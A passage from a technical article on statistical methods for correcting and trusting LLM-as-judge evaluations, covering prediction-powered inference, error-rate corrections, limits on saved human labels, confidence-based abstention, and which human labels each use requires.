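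where $\bar Y$ is the human average, $\bar J$ is the judge's average on each set of pairs, and $\lambda$ is the weight. A weight of 1 gives the 52% above, and a weight of 0 gives the human estimate of 54%. The best weight here is about 0.58, which gives 52.8% with a standard error of 2.0 points. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses such weights to rank several models, setting them close to zero when the judge's predictions barely reduce the variance.

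With a weaker judge, a weight of 1 can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences. If a judge with that agreement rate compared two equally popular models, a weight of 1 would give a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 2.5 from human labels alone. The best weight would reduce it to 2.3. The paper instead uses a classifier, trained to predict where the judge and people would disagree, to filter out unreliable verdicts.

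The labelled pairs must also be a random sample of the pairs whose average the developer wants to know. If people label only the pairs that interest them, the correction may measure the judge's bias on the wrong pairs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* deals with a milder problem, in which a system decides which models people compare next. Because the selection probabilities are known, the researchers can give more weight to comparisons that were less likely to be selected.

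*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with a correction based on the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge picks A on $q_1 = 87\%$ of the pairs where people do, and B on $q_0 = 72\%$ of the pairs where people do. If $p$ is the judge's 58%, the corrected win rate is

$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} \approx 51\%.$$

The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, because dividing by 0.59 magnifies the noise. The noise grows further as the judge gets closer to guessing. The method's advantage is that it still works if people prefer A more often in the labelled sample than in the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

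### How many human labels a judge can save

A developer who uses the best weight and has unlimited judge verdicts can save a fraction $r^2$ of the human labels, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example $r$ is about 0.60, so the developer can save at most 36%. If the two models are equally popular, a judge has to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to halve the number of human labels needed. The majority predictor from the earlier invented example, which agreed with people 81% of the time, would save no more than 38%.

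Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a related limit for any method of correcting a judge. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The theorem applies when each answer is either right or wrong and the human labels are correct.

The formula for $r^2$ shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers a share $b$ of questions correctly, where $b$ is at least one half, and the judge marks the same share of answers correctly. The correlation is highest when the judge rejects some right answers but never accepts a wrong one. Even then,

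$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2b},$$

which is 44% for a model that is right 90% of the time and can never exceed 50%.

Developers are in this position whenever they use an existing model to evaluate a new one that may be better. The theorem doesn't cover a judge that is clearly stronger than the model under test. It also doesn't apply directly to preferences, where a win rate of 54% doesn't measure accuracy. The gain in the example is small simply because the judge and people disagree too often.

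### Letting a judge abstain

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. A developer who needs reliable individual verdicts can accept only the judge's high-confidence verdicts and send the other pairs to people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version of this method with a guaranteed level of agreement with people.

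Checking a judge's confidence against human labels gives a more dependable guarantee of agreement than the judge's stated certainty alone. Suppose a developer wants at least 80% agreement with people, and the judge is confident on 200 labelled pairs. If it matches the human labels on 172 of them (86%), the developer can be 95% sure that its true agreement on such pairs is above about 81%, and can accept its confident verdicts. If it matches on only 164 (82%), the lower limit is about 77%, so the developer has to set a stricter confidence threshold. A developer who tries many thresholds must also correct for the chance that one of them looks good by luck.

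To save money, Jung and colleagues start with a cheap judge and pass a pair to a stronger one only when the first is unsure. They tested this method on Chatbot Arena comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with humans. It guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the pairs, even with judges as small as Mistral-7B.

The guarantee holds on average for pairs like those in the labelled sample. It can fail if the requests or the competing models change, and it does not hold separately for each user. A developer also can't calculate a fair win rate from the accepted pairs alone, because the judge tends to abstain when the answers are close.

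### Which labels each use requires

Outside annotators can supply the labels for general verdicts, but only the users themselves can supply them for person-specific predictions.

| Use | General verdicts | Person-specific predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a judge can replace a human rater | At least three outside annotators per item, on about 100 items | Users' own choices, with other people's guesses for comparison |
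| Correcting a win rate | Outside annotators' verdicts on a random sample of pairs | Verdicts from a random sample of users on answers to their own requests |
| Deciding when to accept a verdict | Outside annotators' verdicts on pairs like those the judge will see | Users' own choices, including enough from people with unusual tastes to check their accuracy separately |

The same distinction matters when developers use human labels to train a judge. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained small open models on 9,615 rated replies from shopping chatbots. One of them, Qwen 3.5 9B, matched the average human ratings of bias, toxicity and personalisation better than GPT-5.6 Terra did. But the annotators rated personalisation by working from a customer profile, so the judge learned the annotators' idea of a personal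 reply. A developer also needs separate labels to test a trained judge, because it will match its training labels unusually well.

Labels from users provide less information when many come from the same person. Suppose 20 users each supply 20 of the 400 labels, and stable differences between users account for a tenth of the variation. The labels are then worth only

$$\frac{400}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 138$$

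independent ones, and the standard error of the human estimate rises from 2.5 to 4.2 points. For an average, it is better to ask 400 users once each. To find out how well a judge predicts individuals, a developer still needs several choices from each user: some to show the judge, others to test it on, and a few repeated ones to estimate how accurate any judge could be.
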